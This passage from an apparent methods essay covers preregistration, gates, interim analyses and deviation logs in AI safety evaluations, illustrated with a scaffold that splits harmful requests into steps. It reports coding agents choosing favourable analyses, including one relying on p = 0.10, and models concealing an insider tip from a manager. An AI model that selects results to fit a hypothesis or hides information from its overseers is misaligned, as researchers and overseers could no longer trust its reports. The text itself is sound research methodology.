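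Tests of newer agents have given mixed results. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which two coding agents reanalysed data from four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused an explicit request to produce significant results, but that is probably the easiest kind of pressure to recognise. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) tested a subtler instruction, which was to choose, among defensible analyses, the result closest to the hypothesis. This barely changed the estimates. For Claude Code, the share that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals, but its verdict on the hypothesis flipped. In one run it relied on a result with p = 0.10 because that was the largest negative estimate. It also tended to write less explicit plans under this instruction. A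 registered decision rule would have prevented this reversal, provided that a person or a script applied the rule instead of the agent.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that agents given different personas explored different specifications, and that many of their reports still passed a methodological review.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined the logs and code behind two agent-written papers and found no experiments that the agents had hidden or misrepresented. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Some collaborators thought that settling on a negative result too early was a similar fault, and in safety research it could be the more dangerous one.

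*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* cites Luo and Asher for the claim that AI scientists p-hack "frequently and without human direction". That seems too strong, because Luo and colleagues found unrequested selection in only two systems, both from 2025, and Asher's agents refused when asked for it. An evaluator who uses an agent can't assume either behaviour, so she should keep its complete logs and give it no access to the confirmatory scenarios until the plan is registered.

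### Five stages

With these precautions, the scaffold experiment falls into five stages.

| Stage | Data | What the evaluator may change |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Scenarios that she will not use again | Anything |
| Registration | None | Nothing from here on, except as the plan provides |
| Gate | 100 further scenarios | Only what the plan lists for a failed check |
| Confirmatory run | 1,500 new scenarios, each in both conditions | Nothing |
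| Follow-up | Any | Anything, if she labels the results exploratory |

Fukui's *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026) divides the work similarly and also shows how earlier data can get back into the test. In each run, ten language-model agents played residents of a facility where the demands on them became increasingly coercive. Some agents had instructions to refuse harmful acts and protect others. Fukui counted keywords to compute two indices, "collective pathology" and "dissociation". The dissociation index rises when the agents produce more protective talk and private monologue and less sexual content.

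The first stage had 480 planned runs in 16 languages and compared groups in which all the agents had the instructions with groups in which none did. Fukui analysed these runs and then registered four hypotheses. Data collection for the second stage began 17 minutes after registration, with 720 planned runs in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the agents had the instructions. The short gap is enough because registration only has to come before data collection. Fukui also scored both stages using the first stage's averages, so the new data couldn't shift the scale.

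The main test, however, used all 1,174 usable runs, including those Fukui had analysed before registering the hypothesis. In this test, dissociation rose with the share of instructed agents (p < 0.0001). Fukui classes the first stage as confirmatory for this index, but runs analysed before a hypothesis was registered can't confirm it. Testing the second stage alone would have avoided this problem, but the test would have been weaker because that stage covers only the range from 30% to 70%.

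Fukui also used the first stage to sort the languages into eight where the instructions raised pathology and eight where they lowered it, and reports that the two groups separated completely (p < 0.001). Sorting any set of numbers into positive and negative produces complete separation, even if the numbers are pure noise. The registered comparison of the two groups (p = 0.0003) is therefore informative only as far as it depends on the later runs.

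The fourth hypothesis shows that a registered criterion can still be too easy to meet. Fukui predicted a correlation above 0.3 between a language's dissociation slope and how readily its culture accepts unequal power. The correlation was 0.47 (p = 0.064), and Fukui counts the hypothesis as supported under the criterion but acknowledges that p missed the usual threshold. With 16 languages, unrelated quantities would correlate above 0.3 about 13% of the time. The abstract also calls all four of the paper's studies preregistered, though the methods section describes the first, on Japanese and English, as exploratory.

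### Rules for floors, ceilings and failed checks

A gate is a check, with a threshold fixed in advance, that an experiment must pass before researchers run or interpret the next stage. The scaffold experiment needs one for floor effects. If the model refuses every scenario in both conditions, the difference is exactly zero, the confidence interval shrinks to a point, and the scaffold passes the equivalence test as harmless. But the model might behave quite differently with the scaffold on scenarios it doesn't always refuse. A ceiling, where nearly every answer is unsafe, causes the same problem.

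| Check | Threshold | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | At least 3 of the 100 gate scenarios draw an unsafe answer without the scaffold | Switch to the harder set B and repeat the gate with 100 scenarios from it. If that fails too, stop and report the failure |
| Ceiling | At most 90 of the 100 do | The same, with the easier set C |
| Manipulation, at the gate | The scaffold splits the request into at least two steps in 95 of 100 runs | Repair the scaffold and repeat the gate once with new scenarios. If it fails again, stop |
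| Manipulation, in the confirmatory run | The same in 1,425 of 1,500 runs | Report the difference and its interval, but draw no conclusion about the effect of splitting requests |

The floor and ceiling rules use only answers produced without the scaffold, so the evaluator can't favour a set of scenarios because it shows a large difference. She should also check how often a rule will fail by chance. If the true rate of unsafe answers is 6%, the floor check will fail about 6% of the time, and if the rate is 1%, it will fail 92% of the time.

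A manipulation check tests whether the conditions differed as intended. The rule for the confirmatory run applies to the whole condition, because the evaluator could bias the comparison by dropping individual runs that failed to split the request, as she did by excluding refusals.

She can also include a positive control, a case where the effect should appear if the measurement works. Wu and Shi found little sign that the model represented an intent to harm in the whistleblower, possibly because their method could not detect one. When they added a sentence saying he wanted to harm his colleague, the reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. For the scaffold experiment, she could run the judge and parser on a model she knows gives unsafe answers.

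### Results that a failed gate made uninterpretable

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested whether models conceal information because it is profitable. Two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played a trading system that had bought shares on a confidential tip. Its manager then asked whether it had received non-public information. In some conditions the position would lose its gains if a report named the source, and in others if the report didn't. A model that lies for profit should deny the tip more often when naming the source would lose the gains.

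The experiment also checked whether the models had understood the rule, with questions such as whether the position would lose its gains if the source were named. The answers fell below the required standard in the conditions needed for the comparison. If a model hasn't understood which answer is profitable, its choice of answer can't show whether it lies for profit, whatever the difference between the conditions. Shkolnikov therefore reports that the experiment couldn't settle the question.

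The original procedure left a comparison out of the results if its check failed. Shkolnikov changed this so that the comparison is still calculated and reported, but not interpreted as evidence about the failed manipulation. The new rule is better because a researcher can't use a failed check to hide an unwelcome result, though it would have been better to include it in the original plan.

Other parts of the experiment remained interpretable. When the manager didn't already know about the tip, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. Shkolnikov registered a further experiment to find out why. Its first run failed its manipulation checks, so Shkolnikov kept the failed run on record, revised the materials and tried again. The second attempt was inconclusive, partly because the condition in which the manager knew half the story didn't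 work as intended. The repository documents why each discarded run was set aside but doesn't include its data, so readers can't check those decisions.

In one unregistered experiment, models concealed more when the prompt spelled out a concealment strategy than when it gave only a motive, by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov had fixed the design beforehand but settled the analysis rules after data collection began, and says the result, though large, should not be described as preregistered confirmation.

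### Losing every hypothesis at the pilot

Tran's study of factual questions began with a registered pilot that tested two hypotheses about what happens after a user argues for a wrong answer. The first was that a classifier would predict whether the model's next answer is correct better than the model's own stated confidence would. The classifier's advantage was 0.06 with an interval that included zero, which met neither of the registered requirements. The second hypothesis was that stated confidence would rise while the classifier's estimate would not. Stated confidence fell by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The plan had specified that the study would continue even if the pilot supported neither hypothesis.

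Tran did so and labelled all later work exploratory, except for two studies with their own registrations. The exploratory work produced the paper's main finding, that models change their answers when the user supplies one but rarely correct an error when the user only objects or asks again. On 200 questions, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 65 errors when the user stated the correct answer and none when the user asked again.

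The two registered studies tested part of this on errors that had persisted after the question was repeated once. Under their rule, the finding would fail for a model if any message without an answer repaired 15% or more of the errors. None did. But the rule compared only the observed rate with the threshold, and some groups were small. If the true repair rate were 20%, a group of 61 errors would still show a rate below 15% about one time in five. Tran acknowledges that observing a rate below 15% is weaker than ruling out a true rate of 15%, and later tested about 300 new errors for each of two models. The results ruled out a repair rate that high for every message without an answer except one that asked the model to answer again.

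A gate also determined which scorer was primary. Tran had registered an accuracy requirement for an LLM judge, which the judge missed, so a simple text match remained the primary scorer. With the judge's labels, corrected by a second reading where they disagreed with the text match, one model repaired 24 of 160 errors, exactly 15%, and the finding would have failed for that model. Without the registered requirement, a reader could reasonably have suspected that Tran picked the scorer that gave the better result.

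### Looking at the results early

An interim look is an analysis of the main outcome before all the planned data are in. The evaluator might want one because half the runs could be enough to show that a scaffold is very harmful. But each look adds another chance of a false positive. If she tests at the 5% level after 750 pairs and again after 1,500, her false-positive rate is about 8%. With five equally spaced looks, it is about 14%. These rates are lower than they would be for independent tests because each look includes the data from earlier looks.

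She can keep the total at 5% by using stricter thresholds. The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a scheme that is very strict early on and close to the ordinary test at the end. At look k of K, the estimate must be at least

C × √(K/k)

standard errors from zero, where C depends on the number of looks and is 1.977 for two.

| Look | Standard error | Required distance from zero | Threshold for p | Smallest significant difference |
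|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 pairs | 1.26 points | 2.80 standard errors | 0.005 | 3.5 points |
| 1,500 pairs | 0.89 points | 1.98 standard errors | 0.048 | 1.8 points |

The early look barely affects her power to detect a 3-point rise, which stays at about 92%, and it lets her stop after 750 pairs about a third of the time. Her estimate of 2.0 points from all 1,500 pairs (p = 0.025) would still be significant. She should leave the equivalence test until the end, when the confidence interval is narrow enough for it.

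Stopping early exaggerates the effect, because she stops only if the estimate is at least 3.5 points. If the true rise is 3 points, the average estimate among experiments that stop at 750 pairs will be 4.4 points. If her experiment stops there, she should mention this exaggeration in the report. While the experiment runs, her software can show her error messages, the number of finished runs and the overall rate of unsafe answers. None of these reveals the difference between the conditions, so checking them doesn't count as a look.

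This scheme requires her to fix the number and timing of the looks. Other methods remain valid however often she looks and whenever she stops. One of them works like a series of bets. She starts with one imaginary dollar, and each time a pair differs, she bets 20% of her money at even odds that the unsafe answer is the one with the scaffold. If the scaffold has no effect, each of these pairs is equally likely to go either way, so she can't expect to make money. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that in such a game the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. She can check after every pair and announce a rise as soon as her balance reaches 20 dollars, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

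This freedom makes the test less sensitive. In the invented results, 105 pairs went one way and 75 the other, which would leave her with 1.2^105 × 0.8^75 ≈ 11 dollars. Unless her balance had passed 20 earlier, she couldn't announce a rise, although the ordinary test gives p = 0.025. Because her list is fixed at 1,500 scenarios, she is better off with the two planned looks. The betting test would suit a company that monitors the scaffold after release, when new conversations keep arriving and nobody knows in advance which look will be the last.

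## Showing that the plan came before the data

A registration date doesn't prove that an evaluator wrote her plan before collecting the data. If the model is already on sale, she could have run the whole experiment, liked the result and then registered a plan to match it. She could hide this more easily than a psychologist could, because her experiment might take only an afternoon of requests to the model, rather than weeks of recruiting and paying participants.

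Vaccaro's template therefore requires researchers to state that data collection has not begun. She accepts that some will lie, but expects the statement to make lying riskier, especially if they also have to share their raw outputs. The requirement probably works best on people who would never lie outright but might persuade themselves that an earlier run was only a pilot.

Readers who don't want to rely on the evaluator's word need evidence that the plan existed on a certain day and that the data did not yet exist. The plan's date is easy to prove, but proving that there was no data is much harder, because even a complete log from the evaluator's account with the model provider would not cover runs from another account.

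### What each kind of record proves

None of the records below rules out a secret earlier run. The last column lists what else each one leaves open.

| Record | What it shows | What else it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private file | Nothing to anyone else, because she can change the file's date | When she wrote the plan |
| Commit (a saved version) in her own code repository | The order of her changes, if she hasn't rewritten the history | The dates, which come from her own computer |
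| Published hash | The exact file existed when she published the hash | What the plan contains, until she releases it, and how many other hashes she published |
| External timestamp | An outside service received the file's hash at a certain time | The same |
| Public registry entry | Anyone can read the plan and see its date | Whether she registered other versions elsewhere |
| Private or embargoed registry entry | The same, once the entry is open | How many other entries she is keeping private |
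| Registered Report | Reviewers read the plan and accepted it before they saw any results | Whether she ran other studies and dropped them |

*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) tests whether an auditor can tell when a reseller of access to language models switches to a cheaper model halfway through a conversation. Before generating the data for each confirmatory stage, Tian committed a file to version control with the hypotheses, thresholds, samples and exclusion rules. The appendix lists the 6 of 23 hypotheses that were not confirmed. This gives readers some reason to trust the record, since a person who wrote the plan afterwards could have left out the failed predictions, but it isn't proof, because a careful cheat would include a few.

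A registry records the date of a plan independently of the researcher. Behavioural researchers commonly use two registries, the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted, which has a short standard form. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, explain that both issue a time-stamped document, which the researcher can publish at once or keep private. According to *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), the Open Science Framework allows an embargo of four years, while AsPredicted lets entries stay private indefinitely.

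Private entries let an evaluator register several analyses and reveal only the one that produced a significant result. If she privately registered ten independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist, each at the 5% level, she would have a 40% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95^10). AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate entries, which stops the crudest version of this. On the Open Science Framework, the unrevealed entries would eventually become public, but a reader would have to look for them.

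Registration can be worthwhile even when nobody can prove that the data were new. Vaccaro gives the example of PROSPERO, a registry for reviews that pool earlier studies. The data for these reviews already exist and reanalysing them requires almost no resources, but researchers still register because they have many choices about which studies to include and how to combine them.

### How a hash commits to a text

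SHA-256, a common way to compute a hash, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Anyone can compute the hash of a file, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash.

The evaluator can therefore publish the hash of her plan today and keep the plan private. When she releases the plan with her results, readers compute its hash and compare it with the one she published. If she has changed even a comma, the hashes will not match.

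Readers can sometimes work out a short plan from its hash. If the file contained only the sentence "The scaffold makes unsafe answers more common", a reader could hash that sentence and a few alternatives and see which one matched. The researcher can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before computing the hash.

She also has to keep the file exactly as it was. Saving it in another program can change the invisible characters at the ends of lines, and then the hash no longer matches, even though every word is the same.

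### A record that only its author can vouch for

Moon's study tested whether models follow a stated scoring rule, with bands for a clear yes and a clear no. One problem with the study is that readers have only Moon's word that the plan came before the data. Moon describes the study's record as "self-attested, not a public preregistration", and lists the steps in enough detail for a reader to see why.

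| Step | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Moon fixed the design, the main hypotheses and their tests before the main run | A hash, but not the exact file that it came from |
| Moon logged each later change with a reason | A chain of hashes that Moon kept |
| Moon finished all the runs and had not yet graded any answers | A timestamp from outside |

Moon kept the hash of the original plan but not a byte-exact copy, so nobody can use the hash to check what the plan contained. Moon reports that no logged change affected the measures, hypotheses or statistics, but this claim relies on the log.

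In a chain of hashes, each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry changes all the later ones. This protects the log against partial tampering, but its owner can still rebuild the whole chain in seconds with different contents. The chain therefore becomes evidence for other people only from the moment an outside service timestamps it.

Moon's plan was timestamped once, after the models had produced their outputs. That was too late to show that the plan came before the results for two hypotheses, one about how models respond to a stated threshold and one about how overconfident they are on multiple-choice questions. Moon measured both from the probabilities that the models assigned to answer letters, so anyone with the outputs could have calculated the results before the timestamp, without a grader. For hypotheses that did need the grader, the timestamp shows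 that the plan came before the grades, provided that Moon hadn't graded any answers earlier. Readers have to take that on trust, because the grader was a downloadable model.

Nothing in the record suggests that Moon wrote the plan after seeing the data, and two of the plan's predictions failed. But Moon could have filled the largest gap in the evidence in a few minutes by timestamping the original plan and keeping a copy.

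Moon also rebuilt the published archive in a new software environment, and every results file came out identical. This shows that the code produces the reported results, but not whether the plan came before the data. Vaccaro similarly disagrees with researchers who consider open code sufficient, because the code of the final experiment doesn't reveal what its author tried first.

### Plans that should stay private for a while

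Safety researchers can have good reasons not to publish a plan immediately. The scaffold experiment contains 1,500 requests for dangerous help, along with a method that may get a model to answer them. Test items on a public web page can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then pass the test because they were trained on it.

An embargo keeps the scenarios out of sight while the study runs, but an entry on the Open Science Framework becomes public after four years, even if its contents are still dangerous. The evaluator would do better to publicly register the hypothesis, the estimand, the sample size and the decision rules, and include only a hash of the file with the scenarios. A reviewer who agrees to keep the file confidential can later check it against the hash. Other readers will then know that she didn't replace the scenarios, though they can't judge the quality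 of the scenarios themselves.

Neither method hides the scenarios from the company that runs the model, because she has to send them there to get answers. If she worries that the company will train on them, she needs a contractual promise that it won't, or a model she can run herself.

In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Scher argues that registration shouldn't require researchers to publish dangerous results. But if a registered study is never published, others may guess that it found something worth hiding, even if its public entry was harmless.

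### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

No registry can show that the evaluator had no data from a model already on sale. She can't have had any from a model that did not exist. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah use this in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. In their protocol, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Develop the procedure on current models and fix every part of it.
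2. Register the procedure, together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model and report the result.

The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether a new model qualifies. Otherwise the researcher could leave out an inconvenient model. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families and setting limits on criteria such as price, benchmark score and the share of unreadable outputs. The plan should also cover what happens if a company releases a new family.

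They tested the protocol on two tasks where they knew there was no effect to find. In one, models judged whether people or AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days to change what people ate, so the later day should have fewer calories about half the time.

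Thomas and colleagues ran both tasks on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with 11 configurations that varied the wording, examples, leading hints, randomness settings and number of items per prompt. They counted a configuration as a successful "hack" if the share of answers that matched the desired one reached a fixed threshold. They then checked whether the same configuration also reached the threshold on the next released model that gave usable answers.

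| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Desired answer | "AI" | "The later day was lower" |
| True share | 0% | 50% |
| Threshold for a hack | 3% | 53% |
| Hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| False effect on the next model, after a hack | 26% | 27% |
| False effect on the next model, after no hack | 10% | 24% |

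The last two rows come from a recount of their published results. Thomas and colleagues attribute the protection partly to prompts tuned to mislead one model often failing on another. That may be true of the peer reviews, although hacks still carried over more often than expected by chance. With the food diaries, a configuration that had just produced a false effect was hardly more likely to produce another than one that hadn't. Most of those hacks seem to have been luck, so new diaries might have removed them just as well as a new model.

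The commitment itself still made a large difference. A researcher free to choose among the 11 configurations could have found a false effect in the diaries on 15 of the 18 models that gave usable answers. A researcher who had to register a successful hack and then wait would have kept the false effect about a quarter of the time. Waiting without registering would not have helped much, because four of the six newest models still allowed at least one hack on one of the tasks.

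Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered it on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model, GPT-5.4, six failed on Grok 4.20. GPT-5.4 was not on the registered list of pilot models. Thomas and colleagues added it for completeness and say that this has no bearing on the confirmatory analysis, but it does affect the count, since starting from GPT-5.3 would have given five failures out of five. Adding GPT-5.4 didn't make their result look better, but the plan had left that choice open.

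To check that the protocol didn't also suppress real effects, they resampled the diaries so that the later day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. The next model detected these effects about as often as a repeat with the same model did, and the confidence intervals overlapped at every effect size. They conclude that the protocol causes no detectable loss of power. That is plausible, but they report no margin for the comparison, and overlapping intervals don't establish equivalence.

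The researcher has to wait for the next eligible model. For someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait would have been 10.3 days and the mean 14.5. Someone who accepts models from only one company would wait longer.

### Where the next model is no help

Many of these results count as hacks only because the threshold was low. With 100 diaries, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires a share of 59%, and only 2 of the 44 hacks reached that. Thomas and colleagues chose the lower threshold to detect small shifts, and they found that the protocol still blocked most hacks at other thresholds, except very low ones. But they did not test the protocol against a researcher who searches until p falls below 0.05.

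The samples are also small. The 95% interval for six out of seven is 49% to 97%, and all seven configurations faced the same new model. The intervals for the larger counts have a similar problem. They are probably too narrow because they treat 11 configurations of one model, tested on the same 100 items, as independent. When Thomas and colleagues let the researcher register the most promising configuration instead of a random one, the protocol blocked at least 60% of hacks. It blocked at least half when the models came from a single company, but that result is based on even fewer cases.

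A more basic limit is that researchers can't answer a question about one model, such as the scaffold evaluator's, by testing a later one. If the rise in unsafe answers disappeared in the next model, the original result might have been a fluke, or the developer might have fixed the problem between versions.

The protocol suits general claims better, such as the claim that language models give more false answers when nobody will read the conversation. Even then, the developer's staff and outside evaluators with early access can test a model before its release date, so they would have to register before they get access.

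For a question about one existing model, the evaluator can ask a colleague to write all 1,500 new scenarios and hand them over only after a registry has dated her plan. Readers then have both people's word that she could not have run the scenarios before the plan was registered.

### Registered Reports in machine learning

A Registered Report provides further protection, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan. A researcher who had secretly run the experiment would then have to run a different one, without knowing how it would turn out. Odd Erik Gundersen, a computer scientist, describes two versions in a column for the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In one, the plan is the first half of the eventual paper. In the other, the journal publishes the plan on its own and the results in a second paper. In both, the journal guarantees to publish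 the results, whatever they are, if the researchers follow the plan.

Gundersen found no Registered Reports in AI. More than 250 journals across all fields accepted them at the time, but none of the twenty top-ranked AI journals did, although eighteen of the twenty encouraged authors to share code and data. He thinks conferences are part of the reason. AI researchers publish much of their work at annual conferences with one deadline and one round of review, which leaves no time to approve a plan, run the experiment and review the results. Researchers with a new idea also hurry to publish before someone else does. Gundersen considers neither a good argument against Registered Reports in journals, where he thinks they belong.

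After a small trial in computer vision, some researchers organised a pre-registration workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, in 2020 and again in 2021. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues explain in *The pre-registration workshop* that authors submitted papers without results, reviewers judged the reasoning and the experimental design, and the authors ran the experiments after acceptance. The organisers hoped to get negative results published and to weaken the incentive to beat the best existing score.

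The first workshop produced a volume of 23 papers, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020). Judging by their titles, most were about computer vision and learning methods, and two on robustness were the closest to safety. The second workshop also produced a volume, but the computer-science bibliography dblp lists no later edition on its page for the series, *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*. The workshops showed that authors would submit papers on these terms, but the main conference would have been a much harder test because a paper there matters more to a career.

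Other proposals are less demanding. Hofman and colleagues suggest registering a prediction study twice, once before training any model and again before opening the test data. When machine-learning researchers tried this in an exercise, it may have kept several from reporting biased estimates of their models' performance. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) debates whether registration should be compulsory in research on language processing. It points out that people use "preregistration" both for plans that reviewers have approved and for plans that nobody has reviewed, which require very different amounts of effort. Vaccaro wants conferences to ask everyone who submits an experiment with AI agents whether they registered it and, if not, why. She also suggests creating separate tracks for registered studies and having funding agencies make registration a condition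 of their grants.

Scher considered a registry for AI safety research, linked to a journal that would publish registered studies whatever they found. Researchers could have seen what others had already tried, and would have had a reason to write up failures. But Scher decided the registry was probably not worth building, because competent reviewers might have better uses for their time, much safety work would stay private anyway, and the registry would fail unless most researchers in the field took part. A failed experiment is also weak evidence if nobody knows how well it was done. Scher preferred two smaller measures: well-known researchers could publicly support publishing negative results, and funders could offer small grants for writing them up.

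## Reporting deviations and unplanned findings

Even a careful plan can leave something out. Suppose the evaluator is halfway through her confirmatory run when she notices that the model responded to several scenarios by asking what the user wants. She finds that a conversion error deleted the request from 60 of her 1,500 scenarios. Her plan has no rule for this. She could keep the affected scenarios, drop them or replace them, and readers will want to know whether the results influenced her choice.

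### A procedure for deviations

Before she changes anything, she writes an entry in a deviation log.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Drop the 60 scenarios without a request from both conditions |
| Date | 14 May, after 800 of 1,500 scenarios |
| Reason | A conversion error deleted the request, so the model had nothing to answer |
| Seen so far | Error messages and about 20 answers without their condition labels. No scores |
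| Registered analysis | We will also report the result for all 1,500 scenarios |
| Which result decides | The one without the 60 scenarios |

Then she runs both analyses and reaches the same conclusion from each. The registered analysis gives a rise of 2.0 points (95% interval 0.2 to 3.8), and the analysis without the empty scenarios gives 2.1 points (0.3 to 3.9). The registered estimate is slightly smaller because it includes the empty scenarios, where none of the answers is unsafe.

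Whether her claim is still confirmatory depends mostly on what she had seen when she made the change.

| What she had seen | Can she still run the registered analysis? | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that reveals the difference between the conditions | Yes | Confirmatory. She reports both results and points out any disagreement |
| Nothing that reveals the difference | No | Confirmatory for what she measured, which may not be the registered estimand |
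| Some or all of the difference | Yes | The registered result is confirmatory and the new one exploratory |
| Some or all of the difference | No | Exploratory until she tests it on new data |

Lakens argues in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) that researchers shouldn't treat every deviation as a fault. He asks how a deviation affects the validity of the conclusion and the severity of the test, which is its capacity to prove a wrong claim wrong. The reasons he lists for deviating are unforeseen events, errors or gaps in the plan, and assumptions or auxiliary hypotheses that turn out to be false. One such auxiliary hypothesis is that the test items measure the property they are named after. If the evaluator had kept the 60 empty scenarios as the basis for her claim, she would have followed her plan but reached a slightly worse answer.

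### A registered study of six models

The scaffold study by Gringras had deviations of several of these kinds. It tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick on 2,617 benchmark items in four configurations:

- **Direct:** the model answers once, without a scaffold.
- **ReAct:** the model alternates between reasoning and acting for up to five rounds.
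- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy can revise it.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the task into parts, answers them separately and combines the answers.

The items came from BBQ, which tests for social bias; TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions; a set of sycophancy questions; and XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether models refuse the right requests. Gringras registered four groups of hypotheses and an equivalence margin of ±2 points, chosen as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision.

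The October 2026 version reports 60,112 scored responses. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer per 14 items. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered it by 0.8 points. Both differences are statistically significant (p = 0.017) and also equivalent to zero within the registered margin.

The pooled equivalence hides large differences between the benchmarks. An asterisk marks results that are equivalent to zero within ±2 points.

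| Change in safe answers (points) | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2* | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6* | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3* | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5* | +6.7 |
| All items | −0.8* | −0.8* | −7.3 |

The multi-agent scaffold looks harmless overall because gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy nearly cancel a large loss on BBQ. It would have failed the equivalence test if the pooled data had included more bias questions. Gringras warns that "safe" means something different on each benchmark and treats the pooled figure as a summary index. The results for individual benchmarks are more useful for choosing a scaffold, although only 4 of those 12 comparisons show equivalence.

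### Predictions that failed

Several of the registered predictions were wrong. The figures for "unknown" answers, refusals and complexity below come from the version of March 2026.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The multi-agent scaffold reduces sycophancy | Answers that resist the user's opinion rose by 2.1 points (p = 0.009) |
| Scaffolds make models choose "unknown" more often on BBQ | 80.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 78.9% without a scaffold (p = 0.32). ReAct produced no increase |
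| The multi-agent scaffold makes models refuse more harmless requests | 13.9% with it and 16.1% without (p = 0.12) |
| Scaffolds do not affect TruthfulQA | Map-reduce lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 64.2% |
| Safety falls as scaffolds become more complex | 72.8% direct, 72.1% ReAct, 72.2% multi-agent, 65.5% map-reduce |

Gringras described the prediction about refusals as disconfirmed, with the effect in the opposite direction. The result (p = 0.12) doesn't support the prediction, but it is only weak evidence for an effect in that direction.

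The prediction about complexity passed its registered test for a trend across the four configurations (p < 10⁻⁷⁰). But safety barely changes across the first three configurations and then drops at the fourth, map-reduce, which accounts for almost all of the trend. Gringras then reordered the configurations by how much of the original task each one preserves. This produced a steadier relationship, but the result is exploratory because the new ordering was a response to the drop.

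In the March version, Gringras cited the failed predictions as evidence that the registration was binding. They suggest that nobody rewrote the hypotheses to fit the results, but they are much weaker evidence that the items, the scoring and the statistical model stayed the same, and some of these changed.

### Judging the deviations one by one

The March version lists nine deviations in a table, although its text gives the total as ten. It describes them all as decisions made "before or during data collection". This description is too vague to establish whether a claim is still confirmatory, because a researcher who changes something during data collection may have seen half the results or none.

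| Registered | Done | Did Gringras also report the registered version? |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy items from a "self-awareness" collection | Questions on which the user has stated an opinion | Items of the first kind now serve as a control |
| An LLM judge scores refusals | Text patterns at first, then the judge | Yes |
| Logistic regression with a random effect for each item | Logistic regression with clustered standard errors | No |
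| Five models | Six, with Mistral added | Yes |
| At most one revision in the multi-agent scaffold | At most two | No |
| A limit of 2,048 tokens for scaffolded answers | 1,024, by mistake | No |

The change to the sycophancy items is the deviation that matters most for testing a hypothesis. The original items asked models about themselves, for example whether they use self-attention (a standard component of language models). A wrong answer to such a question shows ignorance rather than sycophancy. After early data collection, Gringras replaced the items and kept questions like these as a test of factual recall. The new items are clearly a better measure of sycophancy, but the replacement isn't in the table of deviations, and the description of the benchmarks doesn't state whether Gringras had seen results from the old items. That omission is important because researchers tend to examine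 their materials more closely when the results disappoint them. Without this information, it is safer to treat the 2.1-point improvement on the new items as consistent with the prediction than as full confirmation of it.

The refusal scorer is a better example of how to handle a deviation. An earlier version of the paper detected refusals with text patterns instead of the registered LLM judge. Gringras later ran the judge, and the two scorers agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35 over 11,622 responses. Of five exploratory findings based on the text patterns, one held up under the judge, and the other four disappeared, reversed or changed. For example, a measure of agreement fell by 28.6 points with the text patterns but did not change with the judge.

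The replaced regression is harder to assess. The registered model would have allowed for some items being harder than others. According to the March version, the software couldn't fit it, and the estimates were the same in every variant Gringras tried. The October version states that Gringras never fitted a matching version of the registered model, so nobody can compare the two. The main result probably doesn't depend on the replacement, because the 7.3 points are a simple difference between two rates, but the p-values of 0.017 for the other two scaffolds could well depend on it. An evaluator can avoid the problem by trying the model on simulated data before registering it and by naming a substitute in the plan.

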